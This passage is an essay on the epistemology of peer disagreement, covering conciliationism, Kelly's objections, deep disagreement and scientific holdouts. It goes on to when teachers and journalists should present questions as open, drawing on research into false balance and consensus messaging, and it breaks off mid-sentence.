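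Being very sure to begin with is not enough to justify dismissing a disagreement, as another of Christensen's cases shows. A friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and the ticket's number is the sum of three long figures printed on it. You add them, find that the total doesn't match the winning number, and are almost certain that he has lost. Then he adds them himself and says that he has won.

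Suppose each of you adds correctly 99% of the time, a wrong total could be any of a million numbers, and he isn't joking. If he has won, a one-in-a-million event has happened and you have made a one-in-100 mistake. If he has lost, he has made a one-in-100 mistake and landed on the winning number by a one-in-a-million accident. These two cases are equally improbable, so your confidence that he has lost should fall from near certainty to about 50%.

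### Why conciliation is not averaging

The two friends in the restaurant should not settle on $44, which neither of them got. Averaging their levels of confidence instead works for some disagreements but gives absurd results for others. Some philosophers describe conciliation as "splitting the difference" in this sense.

Christensen imagines a doctor who works out a drug dose and is 97% sure of her answer, having allowed for the chance that she made a mistake. An equally good colleague independently arrives at the same dose and is 96% sure. The colleague's agreement should make the doctor more confident, but if she averaged the two figures, her confidence would fall to 96.5%.

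If one doctor is 97% sure that a dose is right and a colleague is 96% sure that it is right, the first doctor should become surer. We can calculate how much surer if we assume that the dose was as likely to be right as wrong before either doctor considered it, and that their errors are independent. The first doctor's odds are about 32.3 to 1 and the colleague's are 24 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 776 to 1, or 99.9%. If the colleague had instead been 96% sure that the dose was wrong, we would divide 32.3 by 24, which gives odds of about 1.35 to 1, so the first doctor should drop from 97% to 57%.

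The result depends on the assumed starting point. Suppose both doctors knew from the outset that this dose is right for 90% of patients. Both estimates already include that fact, so multiplying their odds would count it twice. We have to divide the 776 by 9, the odds for 90%, which leaves about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. If both doctors had looked up the dose in the same faulty table, their agreement would be much weaker evidence, as with any opinions that share a source of error.

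### Kelly's objection

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Thomas Kelly objects that people who give each other's opinions as much weight as their own end up ignoring the evidence they started with. In Christensen's version of his example, Rita and Wayne are equally reliable and study the same evidence, which makes a hypothesis 80% likely. Rita reads it correctly and is 80% confident. Wayne misreads it and is 20% confident. They compare notes and both move to 50%. Given those two opinions, they would have moved to 50% whatever the evidence supported.

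In another of Kelly's examples, two people misread evidence that makes a hypothesis only 30% likely. One is 70% confident and the other 90%, so they compromise on 80%. Kelly finds it hard to believe that 80% is now reasonable. Neither had good grounds for high confidence before they met, and they have learned only that someone else made a similar mistake.

He also imagines an engineer who builds a machine for predicting rain. When it predicts rain, it is right 70% of the time, and so are the engineer and her colleagues. If she bases her forecast only on what people think, she will disregard the machine's reading once she has heard their opinions, even though the machine is as reliable as any of these people.

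Christensen answers that conciliationism is only about how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Responding properly to it doesn't repair earlier mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jack, who hears a bump in the night and decides that there is an intruder, even though he has five pets and an old, creaky house. He finds nobody upstairs, so he infers that the intruder is downstairs. That is a sensible response to finding nobody, but his belief is still unreasonable, because he never had good reason to think that anyone had broken in. In the same way, Wayne can be right to move towards Rita's view and still end up with an unreasonable opinion, because he misread the evidence to begin with.

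Kelly considered a similar answer and disliked its consequences. After their conversation, Rita and Wayne have the same evidence and the same 50% confidence, so it seems odd to call her opinion reasonable and his unreasonable.

Kelly is right that evidence still matters when people disagree about it. But that gives Rita and Wayne little guidance, because each believes they are the one who read it correctly. It would be more useful for them to go back to the evidence together, as the two friends can with a calculator. A layperson often can't assess the evidence and has to rely mostly on the opinions of people who can.

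The two philosophers also disagree less than they appear to. In 2005 Kelly argued that the opposing opinions of two peers cancel out, so one should rely on the original evidence alone. He now thinks that one should weigh the disagreement together with the original evidence. When that evidence is overwhelming, one dissenting peer should make little difference. He also suspects that most of us are too confident about controversial questions in philosophy, politics and history.

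### Private insight and self-trust

Other defenders of the steadfast view look for something that you have and your opponent lacks. Peter van Inwagen has suggested that people may have insights they can't put into words, but your opponent may have one too. The philosopher Richard Feldman imagines two honest people with good eyesight looking out of the same window. One sees the dean standing on the grass, and the other sees nobody. Neither can give the other their visual experience, but both should wonder which of them has a problem. Van Inwagen admits that he can't answer the arguments for suspending judgment, but he can't bring himself to give up his beliefs.

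Some appeal to self-trust instead. You have to use your own mind to judge anything, including how reliable other people are, so perhaps you may give its judgments some priority. But this reasoning would also allow a first-year student to hold firm against her professors. And trusting your own mind doesn't always favour your first answer, because you used the same mind to discover that your friend is good at arithmetic.

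A belief may still seem correct after you learn that others reject it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, although the measurement is more reliable than their appearance.

### A view that counts against itself

Philosophers who specialise in disagreement are divided over conciliationism. When Christensen wrote *Disagreement as Evidence*, he thought that opinion was split roughly evenly, and he drew the awkward conclusion that he should not be confident of his own view. But if he becomes less confident of conciliationism, he has less reason to give way in disagreements generally, including the one about conciliationism. He might then decide that he gave up too much confidence in the first place.

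Elga argues that a basic principle of reasoning can't be correct if following it sometimes means abandoning it. Christensen replies with a principle that hardly anyone would reject, which he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you think casually about a question for ten minutes and reach a conclusion. You then learn that many people, most of them cleverer and better informed than you, have studied it for a long time and independently reached the opposite conclusion. Under Minimal Humility, you should become less confident. But following this principle could also mean abandoning it, because such a group might one day reject it. If that were enough to rule out a principle, the only acceptable views would be those that never require you to lower your confidence because others disagree.

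Elga's solution is that people should conciliate about everything except the right way to respond to disagreement. Critics call this exception arbitrary. A simpler reply is that conciliationism could be true even if nobody were currently entitled to be sure of it. The objection is therefore a good reason to hold conciliationism tentatively, but it gives no reason to be more confident about the restaurant bill.

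### From two people to many

Most public disputes involve far more than two people, and this usually strengthens the case for conciliation among those who are well informed. Knowing that you are sober and sincere can help when a single friend contradicts you, but it hardly helps when ten professors disagree with you and nine others take your side. Drink or dishonesty would explain the disagreement only if it affected all ten of your opponents and none of your nine allies. If one person in 1,000 is drunk or dishonest, and each case is independent, the chance that all ten opponents are is one in 10³⁰.

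Christensen applies this to a dispute in his own field. Suppose a historian has good reason to believe each of the 1,000 statements in her book, and together they imply that the book contains no mistakes. According to a principle called multi-premise closure, it is then rational for her to believe that it contains none. But if each statement is 99.9% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 37%.

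Christensen thinks that closure is pretty clearly false. He has published arguments against it, read the replies and found them unconvincing. By Mill's standard, an opinion that has survived so much criticism deserves more confidence. Yet Christensen concludes that he should probably withhold belief, because many able epistemologists accept closure and he has no reason independent of the dispute to rate them below the people who agree with him. He also can't assume that he belongs to an unusually clever or honest part of the profession, because the philosophers who agree with him about closure disagree with him, and with one another, about other things.

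The same reasoning applies to the origin of COVID-19, because the experts surveyed in 2024 were divided between natural spread and a research accident. A layperson who is 99% sure of either explanation should become much less confident unless they know something important that the experts don't. Nearly all specialists agree that humans are the main cause of global warming, so someone who denies this has strong reason to become less confident, while someone who accepts it has little.

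### Tax cuts and the minimum wage

In one of his two economic examples, Christensen considers the claim that cutting taxes on wealthy Americans will benefit poor Americans. He asks us to suppose that politicians are divided over this, while the vast majority of research economists think such cuts would hurt the poor. The political dispute would then give someone who already agreed with the economists little reason to change their mind. Politicians have access to expert advice, but they also say what their voters and donors want to hear, and the officials they appoint avoid saying things that would get them fired. Someone who disagreed with the economists, however, might well have to revise their opinion.

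This conclusion is conditional. The University of Chicago panel's answers about the 2017 tax bill don't show whether the condition holds, because they were about growth and the national debt. A tax cut that did little for growth could still help or hurt the poor, depending on who received it and which services the government later cut to pay for it.

Christensen supposes that economists are about evenly divided over whether raising the minimum wage would benefit the poor. A voter who thinks it would, and who has reason to respect the economists on both sides, should then become less sure. Christensen allows that opponents are sometimes biased, and more often in politics than in debates about closure, because people have more at stake. But people also tend to exaggerate any argument that supports what they already believe, including the argument that their opponents are biased. He therefore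 recommends being more generous to opponents than one feels inclined to be, especially when one cares about the outcome.

### Evolution and deep disagreement

Christensen remains confident about evolution, even though he can't use the agreement of palaeontologists to persuade fundamentalists who don't accept them as experts.

Philosophers call a dispute a deep disagreement when people disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about the conclusion. Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that argument cannot rationally resolve such disputes, because the two sides lack the shared commitments that any argument has to start from. Feldman disagreed, holding that one side may have much better reasons even if the other side doesn't recognise them as reasons.

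Christensen can keep his confidence without settling this, because he has no positive reason, independent of the dispute, to think these critics are likely to be right. To see why his rule doesn't require him to discredit them first, suppose someone sincerely rejects nearly everything you believe, including that your mind works properly. If you set aside every belief he rejects, you have nothing left to judge him by. If you had to give way to anyone you couldn't discredit without relying on disputed beliefs, you would have to give way to him about almost everything.

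Uncomfortably, both sides can use this defence. A fundamentalist who sees no independent reason to trust palaeontologists can use the same rule to remain sure that the Earth is young. But the rule only determines how much confidence each side should lose because of the disagreement. It doesn't imply that they started with equally good reasons, and the fundamentalist still has to account for the fossil evidence.

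Elga thinks that many moral and political disputes are similar. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions. He argues that once Ann sets aside everything they dispute, she has no definite opinion left about how reliable Beth is, so she need not treat Beth as a peer. Hilary Kornblith, in *Belief in the Face of Controversy* (2010), finds this too convenient. He compares Beth with Zena, a homicidal sociopath who rejects nearly every moral belief that Ann has. Ann has no basis for rating Zena's moral judgment. But she and Beth agree about cruelty, honesty, kindness and much else, and Ann probably asks for Beth's advice, so they have enough common ground for Beth's opinion to count.

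Most disagreements about the climate are not deep. When McIntyre and McKitrick criticised the hockey stick graph, everyone involved accepted that temperature data and statistics should settle the matter. A dispute becomes deeper if one person thinks every official temperature record is fraudulent. Even that person probably trusts weather forecasts, satellite navigation and their doctor, so the two sides can still discuss why some measurements deserve trust and others don't.

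### Scientists who hold firm

If scientists always moved towards their peers' opinions, they might abandon good ideas too early. In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) ask whether this risk justifies holding firm. Their main example is a disagreement in early 2020 between Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led a team of disease modellers at Imperial College London. The two had seen much the same data on COVID-19, mostly from China and Italy, but each held to his own view of what share of infected people would die and whether strict measures would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run.

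Cocchiaro and Trpin first consider whether anything excused the two men from conciliating. Both may have been rational, since early data can support more than one reasonable conclusion, but each still had evidence that his estimate might be wrong because they couldn't both have been right about the death rate. Ferguson also said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Their agreement could have been a good reason to stay confident, but journals had not yet reviewed much of the research, and he may have been counting mostly people he knew, who may have shared his assumptions.

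The better defence of stubborn scientists is that they can help their field. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release, long after the evidence had turned against it. Critics like him force the supporters of a new theory to improve their arguments. In computer models of research communities, some resistance to evidence can keep a community from settling too soon on a false theory. So a field may find the truth more often when its members pursue different ideas than when they all quickly agree.

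Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that scientists face two conflicting pressures and that no formula resolves the conflict. Holding firm is easier to justify when new evidence is likely to arrive and when the two sides are trying different methods. Giving ground makes more sense when two researchers apply the same method to the same data and get different answers. They think Giesecke and Ferguson may both have been rational to hold firm.

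That verdict seems too kind if it is about what the two men believed. A research community benefits when people work on different ideas, but they don't have to be sure those ideas are right. Someone can spend years testing a theory she thinks has a 20% chance of being true, because it would matter if true. Christensen similarly allows that philosophers may do good by defending positions more vigorously than their evidence warrants. But a scientist who expects to fail may not work as hard, so some overconfidence could be useful.

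But overconfidence can do harm when a scientist advises a government. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite a 2022 evaluation that concluded stricter measures would have greatly reduced the pandemic's human toll in Sweden. This is disputed, since Sweden's excess deaths over the whole pandemic were low by European standards. Either way, an official who asks how deadly a virus is needs an estimate that takes other experts' opinions into account, even if the adviser's own research pursues a different theory.

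Cocchiaro and Trpin also mention the question of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Richard Lindzen and Yong-Sang Choi got a low figure in 2011 from observational data, while Steven Sherwood and colleagues got a higher one in 2020 by combining several kinds of evidence. The field may gain if both groups keep developing their methods, but that gives an onlooker no reason to be sure of the low figure.

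### Whether a field's methods are unreliable

Disagreement sometimes leads people to the broader conclusion that the experts' methods don't work. Kornblith makes a careful version of this argument about philosophy. If a field is evenly split between two incompatible answers, at most half of its members are right, whatever the truth is. The philosopher Richard Fumerton remarks that ten philosophers in a room are likely to give ten incompatible answers to a fundamental question, in which case at most one of them is right. If such divisions last for centuries on most of a field's main questions, its methods don't answer those questions reliably.

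Kornblith contrasts philosophy with mathematics, logic and the sciences, where people often disagree at first but tend to reach lasting agreement. At the end of the nineteenth century, some logic textbooks still defended the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of heads makes tails more likely, but nobody who works on probability defends it now. Agreement alone proves little, since fashion experts agree about how wide lapels should be but change the width every few years. Kornblith concludes that most of his own philosophical opinions are unjustified, including the view about justification that he has spent much of his career defending.

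His argument needs much more than the existence of a dispute:

- **The disagreement has to last.** Two friends who get different totals for a bill have not shown that arithmetic is unreliable, because they will soon find the mistake.
- **It has to cover much of the field.** Scientists argue mostly about questions they haven't answered yet. Someone who looked only at those would think that every science was failing.
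- **The people who disagree have to be using the same methods.** A dispute between climate scientists and people who have never studied the climate is no evidence against the methods of climate science.
- **No group can have a better record than the rest.** If one group's predictions keep coming true, we can trust its methods even if the field as a whole is divided.

Philosophy arguably meets all four conditions on many of its central questions. Climate science clearly doesn't meet all four on the cause of recent warming, since specialists have come to agree about it and their past projections have mostly been accurate.

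Fumerton noticed that if philosophers are unreliable, a philosopher's disagreement with you is not much evidence that you are wrong. But if you are a philosopher yourself, you are probably unreliable too, so doubting your opponents' methods doesn't restore your confidence when you have used the same methods.

### Whether there is no fact of the matter

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no right answer. The friends' bill has a correct total, and SARS-CoV-2 started spreading among humans in some particular way, even if nobody ever finds out how. The Earth was roughly spherical even when people disagreed about its shape.

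The best-known argument of this kind is about morality, and it relies on more than the fact of disagreement. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie pointed out that moral codes vary greatly between societies and periods. He thought that scientists usually disagree because they are drawing uncertain conclusions from inadequate evidence, but he did not find that explanation plausible for moral disagreement. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than living that way because they first discovered that monogamy is right. If upbringing and custom explain moral beliefs so well, he argued, we don't need to suppose that people are perceiving moral facts, some less accurately than others.

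The important premise is therefore about why people disagree, and defenders of moral facts can dispute it. They can say that slave owners had an obvious interest in believing slavery was acceptable, which explains their mistake without implying that there are no moral facts. They can also say that societies often share basic values but apply them in different circumstances. Mackie anticipated this reply and thought it explained only part of the variation.

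Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter. If it did, Mackie's conclusion that there are no moral facts could not be true, because philosophers disagree about that too. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral facts, and 26% towards the view that there aren't.

The argument gives even less reason to think that there is no fact about what is warming the planet. Greenhouse gases either caused most of the recent warming or they didn't. Disagreement about a carbon tax may be partly about how to weigh the interests of people alive now against those of people not yet born. Mackie's argument could apply to that part of the disagreement, but not to the temperature record.

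### Whether to wait before acting

Waiting until the experts agree is also a choice, as it was for Laksha and her patient, and it may not be the safer one. Whether to wait depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do and on whether anyone will learn more in the meantime.

A town's engineers might disagree about whether the sea will soon start to flood it. A $10 million wall would prevent $100 million of damage if the pessimists are right, but would be useless if they are wrong. Waiting a year would settle the question, but if the pessimists are right, $20 million of the damage would happen during that year. Building now is worth $100 million times the probability of flooding, minus the $10 million cost. Waiting is worth $70 million times that probability, because the town would spend the $10 million only if it needed the wall, which would then prevent the remaining $80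 million of damage.

| Probability that the pessimists are right | Average gain from building now | Average gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $80 million | $63 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $35 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $14 million |

Suppose the town council was 90% sure that the pessimists were right, and then learned that equally good engineers disagreed. Its confidence might properly drop to 50%, but it should still build now. It should wait only if the probability falls below one third, though that threshold would be higher if the wall were more expensive or the flood slower. If a year of study would not settle anything, most of the reason for waiting disappears.

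So someone who argues for delay because experts disagree still has to compare these costs. The comparison is harder for climate policy than for an imaginary wall, because the costs and benefits fall on different people at different times. Waiting until everyone agrees would also encourage industries to organise doubt, since they could delay regulation for as long as they could find a few dissenters.

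Lower confidence sometimes changes what a person should do. Christensen thinks that if economists are evenly divided over whether a higher minimum wage helps the poor, perhaps he shouldn't spend much money or effort supporting politicians who would raise it. An error could hurt the people he wants to help, and he could instead give the money to a cause whose benefits are better established.

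## When to teach or report a question as open

In 2014 a California school district asked eighth-graders to examine whether the Holocaust really happened or was propaganda invented for political and financial gain. Some people do dispute that it happened, but the assignment presented a well-established fact as something for 13-year-olds to decide. Teachers and journalists can't avoid judging how settled a disputed claim is, because however they present it, they will suggest an answer to their pupils or readers.

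Philosophers of education call teaching *directive* if the teacher aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and *non-directive* if the teacher only wants them to understand the competing views. A directive lesson doesn't have to be a lecture, since pupils can find the answer through a well-chosen experiment. It can also include false views. For example, a class could read Holocaust deniers to learn how they mislead people, without debating whether they are right.

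### Three criteria

In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed the **behavioural criterion**, under which teachers should treat a question as open if a number of people disagree about it. One argument for it is that pupils will meet these disputes outside school anyway. But Bertucio (2016) points out in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* that it would permit the Californian assignment.

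Robert Dearden argued in 1981 that disagreement alone doesn't make a question open, since children argue about spelling and capital cities, which have known answers. He also feared that if teachers treated every dispute as open, pupils would come to think that truth is whatever some group believes. He proposed the **epistemic criterion**, under which a question is open only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable.

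Under the **political criterion**, teachers should treat a moral question as open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equality and tolerance, don't settle it. The philosopher Michael Hand objects that these values determine what a state may enforce, whereas a teacher offers reasons and information. Public opinion can also be badly wrong. Wayne Journell, writing in the education magazine Kappan, notes that most Americans accepted the imprisonment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A teacher who followed prevailing opinion would have taught that it was right. Defenders of the criterion can reply that it refers to democratic values, which condemned the policy even then, and not to majority opinion.

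### Hand's argument and its critics

Hand defended the epistemic criterion in 2008. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, finds two arguments in his work:

1. Schools should above all teach pupils to think and act rationally. If a teacher stays neutral about a claim that has decisive evidence behind it, pupils will learn that agreement matters more than evidence. Teachers should therefore teach such claims directively.
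2. If the evidence is not decisive, a teacher can get pupils to believe a claim only by non-rational means, which is indoctrination. Teachers should therefore teach such claims non-directively.

Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, reject the link between neutrality and irrationality. When a maths teacher sets a problem and withholds the answer, pupils think the teacher wants them to work it out, not that there is no answer. Tillson accepts this objection and raises another against the argument about indoctrination. A teacher can give pupils good reasons for a belief even if those reasons don't make disagreement irrational. Hand himself thinks some people hold religious beliefs reasonably, so they could presumably explain their reasons to someone else.

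Tillson still defends the epistemic criterion for "momentous" claims, which are harmful to be wrong about. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A smoker with lung cancer asks why nobody told him, and his doctor replies, "You never asked." The doctor has acted wrongly, and a teacher who let pupils leave school believing that smoking is harmless would be acting wrongly too. This is a better argument than Hand's because it depends on what happens to pupils who get the answer wrong rather than on a guess about what they infer from a teacher's silence.

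Warnick and Smith recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which teachers say what they believe and why, and invite pupils to consider how they might be mistaken. Tillson worries that this could leave pupils equally confident that dinosaurs existed and that an asteroid killed them. He also doubts that pupils can judge technical debates for themselves. If a class discussion casts doubt on special relativity, the class probably hasn't understood it. Teachers are rarely experts either, so Tillson thinks they should rely on agreement among experts.

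Trevor Cooling's objection is about fairness. Hand rules out moral arguments that rely on the authority of scripture, and Cooling (2012), in *What is a controversial issue?*, thinks this puts too much faith in reason's power to settle questions. He would have teachers treat a question as open if communities with different beliefs disagree about it, provided that they value giving reasons and want to live together peacefully. This rule might require teachers to present the age of the Earth as undecided if creationists met those conditions. Fairness is a poor reason to do that, though it does justify describing religious views accurately and treating the pupils who hold them with respect.

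In *Teaching Controversial Issues* (2019), Emil Sætra objects that the whole debate assumes one rule for every classroom. Sætra thinks teachers should work out both their aims and their methods from their own situation. A teacher in a coal-mining town may well need to teach climate change differently from one in a university city. But whether humans are warming the planet has the same answer in both places, so the situation can affect how a teacher approaches the question without making it any more or less open.

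All these positions are easier to apply if there are options between "open" and "settled". Tillson argues in a later article, *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, that schools should encourage confidence in proportion to the evidence. By that standard, a geography teacher in 1925 should have presented Wegener's moving continents as promising but unproven. It would have been wrong to teach fixed continents as a certainty or to present the two views as equally likely.

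### The criteria applied

| Question | Behavioural criterion | Epistemic criterion | Political criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Open | Settled: yes | Unclear |
| Should governments tax carbon? | Open | Open | Open |
| Should American law let same-sex couples marry? | Open | Disputed | Settled: yes, on most readings |

The criteria differ most clearly on the cause of global warming. Millions of people dispute it, so it is open under the behavioural criterion, but the evidence and expert agreement settle it under the epistemic one. The political criterion gives no clear answer because equality and tolerance have no bearing on what causes warming, though Journell thinks one could use it to call the question open because some pupils object on religious grounds.

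He also discusses a fourth criterion, from the education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, under which a question is open if it is a live issue in politics. He accepts that a science teacher may treat human-caused warming as settled while a civics teacher treats it as open. But a civics class could hold a good debate without pretending that this finding is in doubt. Students could discuss whether Congress should tax carbon, or why politicians dispute a finding that scientists accept.

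A carbon tax is an open question under all three criteria, but some climate policies are not. If a policy would push the burden of pollution onto people in formerly colonised countries, a teacher might rule it out under the political criterion because it violates equality. The policy could still reduce emissions, which is a separate question.

Same-sex marriage is the hardest case for the epistemic criterion, because people who apply the criterion reach opposite conclusions. Petrovic (2016) says in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* that Hand thinks there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality, so teachers should not treat it as controversial. Anders and Shudak (2016) say in *Criteria for Controversy* that same-sex marriage is open by the same criterion, since people on both sides have reasoned about it, including in court. These are slightly different questions, but someone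 who accepted Hand's view of homosexuality would probably reject most arguments against same-sex marriage too.

Bertucio thinks such conflicts are unavoidable. He argues that people no longer share enough moral assumptions to agree on which arguments are reasonable, so the answer will depend on what most educators, or the loudest ones, think. That would turn the epistemic criterion back into the behavioural one. Dearden himself had admitted that serious people can disagree about whether a question is controversial. As Bertucio accepts, the objection is much weaker for scientific questions, because scientists share far more standards of evidence.

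### What teachers do

In 2016 Eric Plutzer and colleagues reported a survey of 1,500 American science teachers. About three in ten were telling pupils both that scientists agree humans are causing global warming and that many scientists think the causes are natural. Bleazby, Thornton and colleagues argue that letting pupils make up their own minds about climate change is inappropriate and potentially dangerous, even when teachers fear being accused of indoctrination.

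In *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy*, Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau (2026) gave 23 teacher trainers in Germany ten short texts about responses to climate change. Working in five groups, the trainers sorted the texts into those that classes should discuss as equally valid and those that teachers could exclude. One text, based on material from the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, denied that humans had been shown to cause climate change and said that carbon dioxide was beneficial.

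The researchers classified the reasons that the 23 educators gave. The most common kind was whether the public was debating something, a criterion that most philosophers reject. It appeared in 66 passages from 18 participants, compared with 59 passages about expert opinion and 23 about whether a view was reasonable. One participant said that views present in society "just have to be discussed in class", because a teacher who left them out might face accusations of indoctrination.

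The counts come from conversations at one university, and people often gave several reasons. The two piles also left no obvious place for a text that is worth teaching as an example of a mistake. Some participants noticed this. One wanted to discuss certain quotations with pupils so that the pupils might realise the quotations were nonsense. Another said that a claim supported by expert agreement belongs in the classroom "simply because it is consensus", but not as a subject for debate.

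### Balance in the news

False balance means giving two sides equal prominence when the evidence or expert opinion is very unequal. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of it, examined a sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural changes explained it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution.

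The study also looked at coverage of what to do about warming and found balance in 78% of articles, according to ScienceBlog. That figure is much less worrying, because whether emissions cuts should be voluntary or compulsory depends partly on values, so reporters have good reason to quote several sides. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts part of the argument about false balance but says that the Boykoffs took it too far by mixing up what the science says with what people should do about it.

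These numbers are out of date. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the count for 2003 to 2006 and found that balanced coverage of the cause of climate change had faded from leading American newspapers by the end of that period. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (Lucy McAllister and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 90% accurately reported the human contribution to climate change. Accuracy fell in 2010, after hacked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public. Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate* reports that accuracy was also lower in some conservative papers, including Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*.

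Even when articles are accurate, the public may not hear from experts in proportion to their numbers. In 2019 Alexander Petersen and colleagues compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with 386 leading climate scientists across about 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles. The two groups were almost equally visible in selected mainstream outlets, so most of the difference came from elsewhere, such as blogs and partisan sites. Some of the articles may have mentioned the contrarians only to criticise them. Still, equal visibility is far from the actual division of opinion among climate scientists.

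### Experiments on false balance

In 2013 Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how balance in news articles affects readers. They randomly assigned 327 people to read different articles. Some gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, some gave only one side, and some were about something else. People who read the balanced version were less certain that vaccines are safe and less inclined to vaccinate their future children. They also thought that experts were less certain.

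One remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Derek Koehler tested this in 2016 by showing people how a panel of economists had answered several questions. The economists nearly all agreed on some questions and were divided on others. Everyone saw the full count of opinions, but some people also read two comments, one from an economist on each side.

People already knew from the count how common each view was, and the comments added no information about this. Yet those who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and they distinguished less clearly between questions that divided the panel and questions that didn't. Even when nearly all the economists agreed, these readers were less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

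Megan Imundo and David Rapp got a more encouraging result in three experiments published in 2021. People who read reports that treated acceptance and denial of human-caused climate change as equally valid gave lower estimates of how many scientists agree that humans are causing it. A statement about the weight of evidence, which told readers that scientists broadly agree, reduced this effect.

These results are consistent if stating the proportion helps but a pair of opposing quotations partly cancels that benefit. Two people arguing are easier to imagine than 97 people agreeing. A reporter should therefore give the proportion and avoid pairing each scientist with a dissenter. Inviting guests in the right proportion is hardly practical, since a television programme would need 33 guests, including one dissenter, to represent a 97% majority.

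### Telling people about a consensus

If people underestimate how much experts agree, correcting them might also change what they believe about the subject. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group read both this and that 88% of climate scientists consider it a crisis. A control group read neither.

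The 97% message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. A typical person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. Beliefs about climate change moved much less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations depending on the belief, so a typical reader was more convinced than about 52% to 54% of the control group. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

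Adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. Calling it a crisis is partly a judgment about how bad the harm is and how urgently people should respond, so leaving the word out avoids overstating the scientific consensus and doesn't seem to make the message less effective.

The samples were online volunteers and did not represent their countries, but earlier studies had similar results. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message about the scientific consensus raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. Too few of the experiments were about vaccines to support a separate conclusion about them.

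The effect on belief may be small partly because people disagree about what a consensus shows. Some of the Americans whom Orchinik and colleagues surveyed became less convinced as agreement rose. Someone who thinks scientists punish dissent will not be reassured when they all agree. Many other people already accept the claim, so the message cannot change their belief much.

Telling people that experts agree can affect their behaviour when they have badly misjudged what experts think. During the pandemic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that about 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. The public's most common guess was 50%. The researchers gave the true figure to randomly chosen members of a sample of 2,101 people, which raised vaccination by about four percentage points. The difference was still there nine months later.

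However, a consensus message has to report a real count of how many relevant people agree with a specific claim. Its persuasiveness doesn't justify it, since a false message might persuade people just as well.

### Trust and real uncertainty

The 27-country experiment gives little support to the worry that declaring a question closed generally makes doubters angrier and reduces trust in experts. The messages worked better on people who had less trust in climate scientists and on people further to the right, mainly because these groups had underestimated the agreement by more. But one short message in an experiment can't show the effect of hearing for years that only fools disagree, or what happens when the experts later turn out to be wrong.

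The scientists who condemned "conspiracy theories" about the origin of COVID-19 in February 2020 made the question look more settled than it was. When people later learned that many experts took a research accident seriously, they had reason to discount the next confident statement. Authorities created a similar problem when they reversed their early advice against masks.

Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust less than officials may fear. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including readers of the BBC News website. When a report gave a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate, people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague verbal warnings that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

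In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. Officials who care only about the current vaccination rate might therefore prefer to leave out the drawbacks, but they will also need people to believe them about the next vaccine.

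The objection is a good reason to be exact about which claim is settled. A teacher can say in the same lesson that humans are the main cause of recent warming and that scientists are unsure how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will bring. Hiding that uncertainty would mislead pupils about the science, and those who found out might doubt the well-established parts.

### Wording a report

A reporter covering the Department of Energy's 2025 climate report could have written that "experts clashed over climate change". That would have been true but nearly useless, because a reader couldn't tell which experts disagreed, about what, or how many were on each side. A better version might read:

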